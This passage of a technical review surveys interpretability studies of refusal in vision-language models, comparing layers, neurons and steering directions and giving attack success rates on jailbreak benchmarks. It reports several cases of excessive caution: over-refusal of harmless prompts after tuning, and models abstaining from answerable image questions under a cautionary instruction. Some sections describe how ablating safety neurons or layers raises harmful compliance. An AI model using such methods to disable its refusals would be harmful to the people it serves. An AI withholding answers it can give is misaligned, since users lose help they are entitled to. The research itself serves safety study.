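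Weng and colleagues later found that MLP blocks in text models write refusal more strongly after post-training, which supports the emphasis on these blocks. It is less settled which layers are involved, since the increase was not always in the last layers, and the shift that Shayegani and colleagues measured in VLMs began in the middle of the network. Nobody appears to have repeated the null-space measurement on a VLM before and after safety fine-tuning.

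### Choosing the neurons before training

Jain and colleagues let training change the weights and then examined the result. Two VLM methods from 2026 instead choose a set of neurons first and allow training to change only those. A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP block. Its incoming weights determine how strongly it activates, and the block adds the neuron's output vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream.

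Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, score a neuron by its average activation ā on a set of inputs, multiplied by its output vector w. They divide the size of the result by the total for the layer:

score_i = ||ā_i·w_i|| / (||ā_1·w_1|| + … + ||ā_n·w_n||)

For example, a layer might have only two neurons. One has an average activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5, and the other has an average activation of 1 and an output vector of length 3. The products are 1 and 3, which sum to 4, so the scores are 0.25 and 0.75. The second neuron scores higher even though it activates half as strongly, because each unit of its activation has a larger effect.

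They calculated these scores for harmful requests in ten languages and for ordinary image questions from MMBench. In each layer, they selected the neurons that were in the top 3% for harmful requests but not for ordinary questions. Training then updated only the incoming weights of these neurons, about 0.03% of the model's parameters. Since the output vectors stayed fixed, training could change when and how strongly a neuron activates, but not the direction of its output.

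The same group then developed a more selective version in *One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the top 10% of neurons in each layer, but keeps only those that qualify both when the harm is mainly in the image and when it is mainly in the text, and that do so in English and at least one other language. This version again updates about 0.03% of the parameters, using only English training examples.

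Both papers tested the selected neurons by switching them off in the original Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives average attack success rates across ten languages.

| Neurons switched off | Harm mainly in image | Harm mainly in text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Selected, ten-language version | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| Random, same layers | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Selected, English-only version | 50.4% | 51.0% |
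| Random, same layers | 28.3% | 20.3% |

Switching off random neurons made little difference, so the selected ones support refusal in this checkpoint. Switching off the selected neurons changed scores on general tests only slightly.

It is less certain what these neurons respond to. The search for neurons in the ten-language version used a prompt stating that the input contained confirmed harmful content and instructing the model to refuse. Some of the selected neurons may therefore respond to an instruction to refuse, or to writing a refusal, rather than to harm itself. Subtracting the top neurons for ordinary MMBench questions would not remove such neurons, because those questions gave the model no reason to refuse.

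### What selective tuning achieved

The next table compares ways of training Qwen3-VL-8B, again using attack success rates averaged over ten languages. The English-only columns come from *One Anchor for All* and the others from the earlier paper by Shi and colleagues.

| Weights that training could change | English data, harm in image | English data, harm in text | Ten languages, harm in image | Ten languages, harm in text |
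|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.7% | 19.6% | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| All | 17.7% | 9.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Ordinary LoRA | 14.8% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| Random neurons, same layers | 19.3% | 12.4% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Selected neurons | 10.0% | 6.9% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

Training the selected neurons worked best in every column. It beat training random neurons by a large margin with English data, but only slightly with data in ten languages. Neurons could apparently be trained to support refusal even if switching them off had made little difference to it.

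A likely explanation is that information about harm is available in many places, as the probes on attention heads suggested, so many different neurons could learn to turn it into a refusal. Strengthening the existing safety neurons is therefore one of several workable ways to produce refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change any neuron, might build part of the new refusal behaviour elsewhere.

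Full fine-tuning may have performed poorly because of its learning rate. Shi and colleagues describe the training settings as matched, but a learning rate that works for updating 0.03% of the weights may be too high for updating all of them.

The selective methods did little damage to general ability. With the ten-language version, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 66.6 to 67.5 on MM-Vet and from 67.7 to 69.4 on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. The benefit was clearer in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, whose MM-Vet score was 47.1 before tuning, 30.0 after ordinary LoRA and 51.0 after selective tuning.

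Over-refusal varied by model. After ten-language tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from none. After English-only tuning, it refused 14 of 218 harmless MM-Vet questions, down from 15. Gemma-3-4B refused 20 of these questions, up from four and slightly more than after full fine-tuning or LoRA. Restricting training to safety neurons therefore doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal.

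### Middle-to-late layers again

In the original Qwen3-VL-8B, the number of safety neurons rose with depth, peaked between layers 20 and 30, and fell after layer 32. That profile comes from one checkpoint, but *One Anchor for All* adds a comparison of neuron scores before and after tuning. The scores of the five top-ranked neurons increased after tuning, most noticeably in the middle-to-late layers.

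The same neurons have a larger effect than before, which looks like amplification in place, but the method made this result very likely. Training could change only the selected neurons, so any improvement in refusal had to come from changes to them. Each score is also a share of its layer's total, so a neuron's score can rise because others in the layer have become less active.

Shi and colleagues also plotted the activations of the original and tuned models on harmful requests that the original had answered. The two sets began to separate at around layer 8 when the harm was in the text and around layer 12 when it was in the image. The researchers suggest that the model needs more layers to combine the image and question before it can recognise the harm. This is plausible, but they used t-SNE, a plotting method that preserves local neighbourhoods rather than overall distances, so the plots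 are at best a rough guide to the layer where the two sets separate.

A more informative experiment would fine-tune all the weights and then switch off the original safety neurons in the tuned model to test whether refusal still depends on them.

### Learned features and model diffing

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to describe. Sparse autoencoders try to get round this by breaking an activation into a small number of features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, give the standard form:

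f(x) = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

Here x is the activation, f(x) lists how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ is the activation rebuilt from those features. E, D, b and c are learned, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training encourages most of the others to be zero too. An activation might be roughly 2 times a "knife" direction plus 0.5 times a "kitchen" direction, with thousands of other features at zero.

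Model diffing uses these features to compare two checkpoints. Researchers can check whether a feature is more active after training and whether its direction has changed. If the activation above became 2 times "knife" plus 1.5 times "refuse", the model would still recognise the knife as before, but would now also have a refusal response to it. In principle, this kind of evidence could separate the four outcomes.

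Comparing features between checkpoints is meaningful only if the features correspond. Batra and colleagues ensured this by initialising the second autoencoder with the first one's dictionary. When they trained an autoencoder from scratch on a VLM, their method selected ten supposedly spatial features, but these fired on every test example and removing them changed nothing. Using one dictionary for both checkpoints is simpler but can miss features that training creates.

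### A VLM trained on threatening pictures

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare VLMs' activations before and after training on images with a menacing atmosphere. They generated 700 such images from the abstracts of AI safety papers, and trained the models to answer 4,200 neutral questions about them, such as what an image shows. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals, so this isn't strictly safety fine-tuning, though its purpose was to make the models safer.

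The training seems to have worked. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average attack success rate over three benchmarks fell from 42.1% to 15.9%, almost the same as after training on VLGuard (16.0%). The new model refused 3.5% of harmless MM-Vet questions, compared with 10.8% for the VLGuard model. The published comparison gives no refusal rate for the model before training, so we can't tell from it whether the training increased over-refusal.

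Yang and colleagues found one feature, which they call a safety-oriented persona feature, that was more active on safety test prompts after training. Adding it to the original model lowered the attack success rate, and removing it from the trained model raised the rate. They conclude that training made the model internalise caution.

The two interventions are good evidence that the feature affects safety. They are also consistent with fine-tuning strengthening the feature where it already was, since the original model could already respond to it. They don't identify what the feature represents, because a feature for refusal, danger or a cautious tone could produce the same results. Other features may also have changed, so this one may not account for the whole improvement.

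It is also unclear whether the pictures caused the change. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training answers and the prompts for the images, so the models may have picked up some of its caution from the wording. Yang and colleagues compared image training with training on text-only safety data and on a mixture of the two. Training on ordinary pictures, with answers from GPT-4o-mini, would be a more direct control. They attribute the weaker results of text-only training to its leaving the visual pathway unchanged, but that can't be the full reason, because their image training also froze the vision encoder and updated only the language model.

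### Features that serve the harmful answer

Batra and colleagues compared text backbones with the VLMs built on them, not checkpoints before and after safety fine-tuning, so their work concerns vision-language adaptation. It includes a safety result from one VLM, PaliGemma 2.

They first looked for features whose direction had changed substantially during adaptation and that were active when the model processed images. They kept those that fired more often on unsafe image requests than on ordinary questions. They also replaced the questions with neutral ones to exclude features that only responded to particular words. This left 1,061 candidates.

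To test a candidate with direction v, scaled to length one, they removed the part of each text token's activation that lay along it:

y → y − (y · v)v

Removing the best feature for each of six kinds of harm lowered the attack success rate by 18 to 28 percentage points (average 24) and changed accuracy on ordinary image questions by less than one point. The average reduction across all 1,061 candidate features was 9.7 points, so the 24-point average reflects the selection of the best features.

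Switching off these features made the model comply less, whereas switching off the safety neurons of Shi and colleagues made Qwen3-VL-8B comply more. The two sets must have different functions, even though both respond more to harmful requests than to ordinary ones. The PaliGemma features probably help the model interpret or describe the harmful content that its answer depends on. A model that can't detect the weapon in a picture can't give useful advice about it, and would appear safer without having refused anything. Batra and colleagues had to filter out some candidate features because removing them caused the output to break down.

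If an "unsafe" feature is weaker after safety fine-tuning than before, that alone doesn't show that training has damaged harm recognition or improved refusal. Researchers have to switch the feature off and see which way the model's behaviour changes.

The same paper shows how to make that comparison across checkpoints, although only for spatial reasoning. The researchers removed ten features from PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning. On average, this lowered accuracy on the relevant spatial relations by about 3 points before tuning and 12 points after. The features thus mattered more in the tuned model, as expected under amplification in place. However, the researchers had chosen the ten features for their large effects in the tuned model, which would exaggerate the difference. A safety version of this experiment should choose some features from each checkpoint.

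### Shift vectors

A simpler comparison skips the search for new features and asks how far existing concepts have moved. Khayatan and colleagues, in a paper at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, calculated a shift vector for each concept in a fine-tuned multimodal model. This is the average difference between the two models' activations on the inputs where the concept appears:

shift = mean(activation after training − activation before training)

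Adding these vectors to the original model's concepts recovered many of the fine-tuned model's concepts. Much of the change could therefore be described as moving existing concepts by a fixed amount.

This did not test safety fine-tuning, and refusal may behave differently. A fixed vector shifts every input equally, but a safety-tuned model has to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. Jain and colleagues' ΔW does this by affecting some inputs and not others. If a separate shift for harmful requests reproduced the tuned model's refusals, that would show that the layers after the shift could already produce refusals. If it didn't, the later weights must have changed as well.

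### Safety tuning an encoder that can't refuse

CLIP, which many papers also call a vision-language model, has no text decoder, so it can't generate text like the VLMs discussed so far. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a single vector. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together, so a search system can find the image whose vector is most similar to a caption's. Since CLIP can't refuse, safety means that it doesn't match queries with unsafe content. Many text-generating VLMs use CLIP's image encoder as their vision encoder.

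Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to redirect unsafe images and captions towards safe content. *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (WACV 2026) introduced SafeGround, a set of metrics that scores safe and unsafe queries separately. Safe-CLIP was less safe than the original CLIP on safe queries, which a test using only unsafe queries would not have shown.

The geometry suggests a possible reason. Suppose a harmless caption has a similarity of 0.8 to a suitable image and 0.3 to an unsafe one. If training pulls unsafe images towards safe captions, the second figure might rise to 0.7, and the unsafe image becomes a much closer competitor. (These numbers are invented.)

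The paper's alternative, Unsafe Weights Manipulation, involves no training. It compares activations on safe and unsafe examples to find the weights that matter most for unsafe content, and reverses their signs. The paper reports that the edited model is safer than the original CLIP on unsafe queries and performs better than the safety-tuned encoders on safe queries.

If a VLM used an encoder trained to represent unsafe images similarly to safe ones, its language model might receive less information about the danger. Harm recognition could then be lost before the language model processed the image, which may count as removal rather than relocation. Shayegani and colleagues and Yang and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen, so their before-and-after comparisons can't test for this.

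## Experiments that alter activations or block layers

A layer can carry readable information about harm without influencing refusal. Researchers test a layer's influence by changing its activations or skipping it, then checking whether the model still refuses.

*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* shows the difference in the vision encoder of one Qwen3-VL-4B checkpoint. At layer 20, safe and unsafe images separated clearly along the difference between their mean activations. The researchers then changed the size of the visual tokens' component along such directions, around that depth and earlier in the encoder. The table shows how often the model refused unsafe images and difficult safe ones.

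| Change to the component | Layers 7–10, unsafe | Layers 7–10, safe | Layers 18–20, unsafe | Layers 18–20, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 32% | 84% | 32% |
| Moderate increase | 94% | 60% | 82% | 32% |
| Large increase | 6% | 8% | 80% | 66% |
| Reversal | 96% | 88% | 84% | 20% |

Despite a clear separation at layers 18 to 20, the researchers could hardly change refusal of unsafe images there. Refusal of safe images, however, rose as high as 66% and fell as low as 20%, so the paper's conclusion that the direction has limited influence at this depth isn't quite right.

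Changes at layers 7 to 10 had much larger effects, which the paper describes as control over refusal in both directions. But they affected safe and unsafe images alike, and the gap between the two refusal rates fell from 52 points at the start to 8 after the reversal. Badly distorted visual tokens might make a model refuse nearly everything, or nearly nothing, even if the direction has nothing to do with safety. Scaling up all the language model's activations by 20% made it refuse 98% of both kinds of image. An increase in refusals of harmful requests is therefore hard to interpret unless the intervention is also tested on harmless ones.

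The other studies below also examined one checkpoint of each model, apart from one comparison of behaviour before and after safety fine-tuning.

### Correcting the shift that images cause

Vision-language models (VLMs) often answer harmful requests that come with an image even when they refuse the same requests in text. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B by comparing each request that included an image with a text version in which a caption replaced the image.

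Probes on the middle layers separated safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy for the captioned versions and about 65% for the image versions. The text probes classified about 95% of the safe image requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Images seemed to shift requests towards the side that the probes classified as safe.

*Internal Activation Revision* reports a similar failure in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Probes trained on text transferred well to a different text dataset, where about 85% of attention heads stayed above 80% accuracy, but fell to chance on image requests. The information about harm may still have been there, because an image could move it to a direction that a text probe doesn't detect. Probes that Zheng and colleagues trained directly on image requests did much better than 65%, though they may have partly detected the type of picture.

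Zou and colleagues also measured how closely the shift caused by the image aligned with the shift from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Even blank images caused some shift towards the safe side, so the picture's content can't be the only cause.

Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along this direction. If s is the direction from unsafe to safe text, then

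m = activation(image version) − activation(captioned version)

corrected activation = activation(image version) − ((m · s) / ||s||²) s

Suppose the safety axis s is (1, 0), the captioned version of a request is at (−3, 1) and the image version is at (1, 5). The shift m from the captioned version to the image version is (4, 4), and its part along s is (4, 0). Subtracting that part from the image version gives (−3, 5), which matches the captioned version on the safety axis but keeps the rest of what the image contributed.

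The table shows attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench for five VLMs.

| VLM | Text only | Generated pictures, before | Generated pictures, after | Pictures of text, before | Pictures of text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% | 38.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 30.1% | 60.5% | 32.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% | 40.5% | 72.0% | 43.3% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% | 37.1% | 69.0% | 41.7% |
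| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 74.4% | 45.4% |

The correction lowered every model's attack success rate for image requests to slightly below its rate for text. Scores on MM-Vet fell by at most 1.2 points in the four models tested. The layers after the correction must therefore still have been able to produce refusals to image requests.

An attack success rate of about 40% is still high, but the results for individual types of harm in LLaVA-1.5-7B help to explain it. In the eight of the benchmark's 13 scenarios that the paper lists, including fraud, hate speech and physical harm, the average attack success rate for pictures of text fell from 53% to 10%. If the overall average weights all scenarios equally, the rate in the other five must have fallen only from about 96% to 88%. The model also complied with about 92% of the text requests in those five. The correction thus reduced attack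 success much more in scenarios where the model already tended to refuse text requests, as one would expect if it restores inherited refusal.

The result is weaker evidence that the model recognised the harm in the picture, because ShiftDC takes the position on the safety axis from the caption, which therefore supplies the information that triggers the refusal. The model writes the caption itself, though, so it must be able to extract some of the relevant content from the image. A correction that used only the image activation would be better evidence that the information was already in that activation.

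*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the activations of image requests shift away from the text activations on which developers trained the backbone to refuse. The paper's method, CMRM, counteracts this shift while the model runs, without further training. In LLaVA-7B, it reduced the rate of unsafe answers to image requests from 61.53% to 3.15% in the best reported result, which may not be typical.

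### A correction at right angles to refusal

ShiftDC acts directly on an axis related to safety, so it isn't very surprising that it changes refusal. Guo and colleagues designed a less direct test. They averaged the shift between text requests and versions of the same requests in other media, then removed the part along their refusal direction. The remainder is a drift vector, g, at right angles to that direction. They subtracted a multiple of it from each activation:

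new activation = old activation − λg

The subtraction leaves the refusal score unchanged at the layer where it is applied. Suppose the refusal direction is horizontal, g is (0, 1) and a harmful image request has activation (2, 6). With λ = 4, subtracting λg moves the activation to (2, 2), and its refusal score is still 2. Any increase in refusal must come from how later layers process the new activation.

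Larger values of λ generally lowered attack success in all three models tested, although very large values also damaged general ability. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small correction in earlier layers raised refusal scores in the middle to late layers. The scores rose much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and most for the harmful requests that the model had originally answered.

This is among the best evidence that VLMs keep a working refusal mechanism that image requests fail to trigger. It would be hard to explain if vision-language adaptation had removed the ability either to recognise harm or to refuse.

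Guo and colleagues turned this into a method called ReGap. It runs the prompt once with a small correction, checks how much the refusal score rises, and applies a stronger correction if the rise is large. The table compares attack success rates under ReGap and ShiftDC.

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | ShiftDC | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, Omni-SafetyBench images | 82.1% | 53.0% | 17.1% |
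| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MM-SafetyBench | 76.8% | 46.3% | 14.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, Omni-SafetyBench images | 86.4% | 70.7% | 30.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, MM-SafetyBench | 69.8% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, Omni-SafetyBench images | 83.8% | 54.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, MM-SafetyBench | 58.1% | 26.9% | 36.3% |

ReGap did better on Omni-SafetyBench in every model, but ShiftDC did better on MM-SafetyBench in two of the three. The researchers estimated the drift from a separate part of Omni-SafetyBench, so their vector may partly reflect how that benchmark presents its requests. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the correction barely helped on MM-SafetyBench, which suggests that a single vector can't describe what every kind of image does to a request.

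Attack success can also fall because an intervention has damaged the model. These three models also accept audio, and ShiftDC reduced attack success on audio requests in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B from 56.6% to 1.0%. But the model's accuracy on ordinary audio questions fell from 66.0% to 3.2%, so it had probably stopped giving sensible answers to audio. Its accuracy on image questions didn't fall, which makes the image results more credible.

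### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

These corrections raise the question of whether images prevent the model from recognising harm or interfere with refusal after the model has recognised it. In the text models that Zhao and colleagues studied, activations at the end of the user's instruction reflected harmfulness, and activations at the end of the chat template reflected refusal.

Zou and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both took activations from the final position of the prompt. If VLMs resemble those text models, the activations there mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A harmful image request might look "safe" at that position only because the model is about to answer it, and the harm could still be readable a few tokens earlier. Zou and colleagues call the problem a distortion of safety perception, but their probes don't rule out this alternative.

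In the ShiftDC paper, VLMs labelled requests as safe or unsafe, and they were less accurate with images than with text. This suggests that images interfere with the models' ability to recognise unsafe requests. Applying ShiftDC raised accuracy to about the level for text, but this is weaker evidence, because ShiftDC gives each image request the safety score of its caption.

The distinction also affects how to interpret the drift experiment. The refusal direction that Guo and colleagues used contrasts refused with answered harmful requests, so a vector at right angles to it can still have a component along a separate harmfulness direction. Subtracting the drift might immediately make a request look more harmful, which later layers would turn into refusal, or it might leave apparent harmfulness unchanged and remove something blocking the later layers. Either would produce the delayed rise in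 refusal scores.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by adding Zhao and colleagues' question about whether the prompt could cause harm to harmful image requests, with and without the drift correction. If the correction changed the model's answers from no to yes, it would be restoring recognition of harm. If the model already answered yes without the correction, the problem would lie in the step from recognising harm to refusing.

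*Internal Activation Revision* shows that intervening on refusal alone may be enough to change a model's behaviour. In the most successful version, the researchers paired each harmful image request with a refusal and with a harmful answer. They averaged the difference in activations between the two and added the resulting vector at selected attention heads while the model generated its answer. The request is the same in both cases, so the vector should mostly represent refusal rather than harm. Across three VLMs, attack success fell by an average of 52.98% on MM-SafetyBench and 34.34% on VLGuard's harmful questions about harmless images. Accuracy fell by 7.72% on ScienceQA and 1.17% on GQA, a test of visual reasoning.

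### Refusal directions from text

If VLMs inherit refusal from their text backbones, a direction computed entirely from text should also control refusal of images. MMAligner's pushing experiments suggested that it does, and D'Incà and colleagues tested the idea more widely. They strengthened each activation's component along a text-derived refusal direction, one layer at a time, while the model captioned safe and unsafe images. At nearly every layer, this made the three models they studied refuse more unsafe images than safe ones.

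Strengthening the refusal direction could also cause severe over-refusal. With the intervention at layer 10, Gemma3 4B refused 96.4% of the safe images. The full method, MARS, therefore subtracts the average activation for randomly coloured images before it measures alignment with the refusal direction, and strengthens the direction only when the alignment is positive. It also chooses the layer using text data and limits how far the activation can move. The table gives refusal rates for one checkpoint of each of five models.

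| Model | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, after | Safe images, before | Safe images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low initial rates aren't necessarily failures, because describing an unpleasant picture is often harmless. A direction learned from text made the models treat safe and unsafe pictures very differently, so the later layers must respond to refusal signals in much the same way whether or not the prompt contains an image.

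The coloured images were essential. Without them, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images as well as 97.1% of unsafe ones. Accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, stayed the same in four models but fell from 50.8% to 38.2% in Qwen3.5. The paper attributes this drop to "modest over-refusal", but a loss of over 12 points is large.

These findings seem to contradict Zou and colleagues, who found that images push requests towards the safe side. D'Incà and colleagues found that even safe images align with the refusal direction. The models may behave differently, but the studies also use different measurements. Zou and colleagues compare a request with its captioned version, while D'Incà and colleagues measure the angle between the raw activation and the refusal direction.

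An activation can have a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction even when the image has shifted it towards the harmless side. Suppose the harmless text mean is (4, 0) and the harmful text mean is (8, 0), so the refusal direction points to the right and the boundary halfway between them is at 6. An image request at (5, 3) lies on the harmless side of the boundary, yet its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 0.86. If its captioned version is at (7, 0), the image has moved the request two units towards the harmless side. The cosine is high because all the activations in this example, including the harmless ones, lie to the right of zero.

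### Safety instructions and withheld answers

A safety instruction can also change how often a VLM refuses, without changing its weights. Zou and colleagues examined a prompt that tells the model to check the image carefully and reject unsafe requests. The prompt moved activations towards the unsafe side at most layers for both safe and unsafe requests, which would explain why such prompts tend to cause over-refusal.

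Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked whether models that declined to answer when told to abstain had lost the visual information or still had it but did not report it. They tested one checkpoint each of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and Phi-3-Vision on ordinary questions about images, first normally and then with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. The questions were harmless, so the study concerns excessive caution rather than refusal of harmful requests. It also tests the effect of an instruction, not of fine-tuning.

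To measure dependence on the image, they corrupted it and recorded how much the score z of the model's original first token fell at each layer:

visual influence = z(original image) − z(corrupted image)

The models' sensitivity to the image stayed substantial when they abstained, and the paper concludes that they could still see the answer. But when a model abstains, its first token starts a refusal, so the measurement shows that the image affected the decision to abstain. A model that abstained because it couldn't make out a small object would also be sensitive to the image.

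The intervention provides better evidence. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the mean activation for answered questions from the mean for abstentions, and used the resulting vector to suppress abstention. The table shows the results on GQA and on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are present in an image. "Instructed" means with the safety instruction, and "suppressed" means with both the instruction and the intervention.

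| Model and dataset | Abstained, default | Abstained, instructed | Abstained, suppressed | Correct, instructed | Correct, suppressed | Wrong, instructed | Wrong, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 0% | 28% | 5% | 53% | 63% | 19% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 0% | 56% | 1% | 41% | 68% | 3% | 33% |
| LLaVA-v1.6, GQA | 0% | 3% | 1% | 73% | 75% | 24% | 24% |
| LLaVA-v1.6, POPE | 0% | 4% | 1% | 81% | 86% | 14% | 13% |
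| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 4% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 27% | 25% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 6% | 36% | 10% | 55% | 85% | 9% | 5% |

On a third dataset, VQA-v2, the instruction raised abstention from zero to 32% in Qwen3-VL, from zero to 13% in LLaVA-v1.6 and from 7% to 44% in Phi-3-Vision. Suppression then lowered it to 9% in Qwen3-VL and 33% in Phi-3-Vision. Steering the activations in the opposite direction made the models abstain more.

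Phi-3-Vision's results on POPE are a good example of withheld information, because suppression raised correct answers by 30 points without adding wrong ones. Qwen3-VL's results on VQA-v2 are nearly as clear, since suppression raised correct answers by 18 points and wrong ones by 5.

On POPE, however, Qwen3-VL's correct answers rose by 27 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30. POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would have done about as well. Either the model had abstained mostly on questions it couldn't answer, or the intervention damaged the answers it recovered. The paper calls the increase in wrong answers modest, but they rose from 3% to 33%.

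Suppression worked best in the later layers, possibly because those layers determine whether a model abstains. The method could also explain this result. The researchers subtracted the difference between abstentions and answers at each layer, so if the two hardly differed in the early layers, there was little to subtract there. They also measured activations as the model produced its first token. In the later layers, those activations may already encode the opening word of a refusal, so changing them could be closer to replacing that word than to reversing a decision to abstain.

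The pattern resembles an added gate, in that visual information survives until a late step blocks the answer. The instruction produced this pattern temporarily, without any change to the models' weights. Safety fine-tuning could therefore plausibly raise refusal in a similar way, by making the model behave as though such an instruction were always present, but none of these experiments tested this.

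### Blocking layers

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) skipped layers in one checkpoint each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Attack success rose most when they skipped layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision and layers 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL. Both groups of layers are about halfway through the text decoder. In LLaVA-OneVision, activations for harmful and harmless inputs also differed most at layer 17.

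The paper calls these components "unsafe channels", but blocking them made the models comply more, so they must normally support refusal. General damage to the models seems unlikely to explain the increase, because the researchers used a classifier that detects harmful content, and it should not have counted garbled text as harmful.

In LLaVA-OneVision, bypassing the MLP blocks in layers 16 to 18 raised attack success on requests about physical harm much more than making attention uniform in the same layers. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding in text models that MLP blocks produce much of the refusal signal. The comparison is uneven, though, because bypassing an MLP block removes its whole contribution, while uniform attention still contributes to the layer's output.

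As a repair, Fu and colleagues found directions in the MLP outputs along which malicious requests vary much more than benign ones, and projected activations away from them. On MM-SafetyBench, attack success fell from 36.5% to 9.1% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 36.3% to 8.7% in Qwen2.5-VL. Using random directions instead left both rates almost unchanged, so the choice of direction mattered.

The choice of layer mattered less. The next table gives average attack success when they applied the repair at different depths.

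| VLM | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.1% | 11.5% | 13.8% |

The repair worked best at the middle layers in both models, but in Qwen2.5-VL the advantage over the early layers was only 0.6 points. A repair can evidently work at many layers, even if blocking only a few of them seriously damages refusal.

### Why the studies identify different layers

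The table below shows where each intervention had its largest effect on refusal or abstention. Layer numbers refer to the text decoder unless noted otherwise.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Most effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision | Block the layer | 16–18 |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Block the layer | 12–14 |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Strengthen the refusal direction | 16 |
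| D'Incà and colleagues | InternVL 3.5 8B | Strengthen the refusal direction | 19 |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Gemma3 4B | Strengthen the refusal direction | 31 |
| Gupta and Chakraborty | Qwen3-VL-8B and two others | Suppress abstention | Later layers |
| *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* | Qwen3-VL-4B | Steer visual tokens | 7–10 of the vision encoder |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the layer numbers refer to different components. Layers 7 to 10 are in a vision encoder, which processes the picture before the language model receives it, so their numbers can't be compared directly with those of layers 16 to 18 in a text decoder.

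Some of the variation in peak layer comes from differences between the models. D'Incà and colleagues used the same test on three VLMs and found peaks at layers 16, 19 and 31. The peak at layer 31 was in Gemma3 4B, close to the model's final layer.

The choice of test must also explain part of the variation in which layers matter, because different tests identify different layers in the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Strengthening the refusal direction worked best at layer 16, suppressing abstention worked best in later layers, and Shi and colleagues found most of their safety neurons between layers 20 and 30.

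A simplified network shows how this can happen. Suppose a VLM with 30 layers writes a signal for harm at layer 10, turns it into a signal for refusal at layer 18, and turns that into words at layer 26. Each test would then favour different layers:

- A probe for harm works from layer 10 onwards.
- Blocking layer 10, 18 or 26 stops the refusal.
- Adding a refusal signal works only before layer 26, since nothing reads it afterwards.
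- Removing the refusal signal works only from layer 18, since it doesn't exist before then.

These results are all correct, but none of them alone identifies a single layer responsible for safety. The different layers in the table could belong to one process that runs through much of the network.

Comparing base and safety-tuned checkpoints therefore requires applying the same intervention to both, with the same prompts and at the same strength. Otherwise a difference between the tests could look like relocation, as it could when attention heads are scored in different ways.

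As a baseline for ReGap, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on VLGuard, which lowered its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 76.8% to 36.2%. They compared the behaviour of the original and tuned checkpoints. Measuring the drift that images cause in these same two checkpoints would show whether fine-tuning had reduced it or had taught the model to refuse in spite of it. Subtracting the drift from the tuned checkpoint would then test how much of the original problem remained. If this barely increased refusals of harmful images, fine-tuning had probably already dealt with the same weakness.

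## What survives when further training weakens refusal

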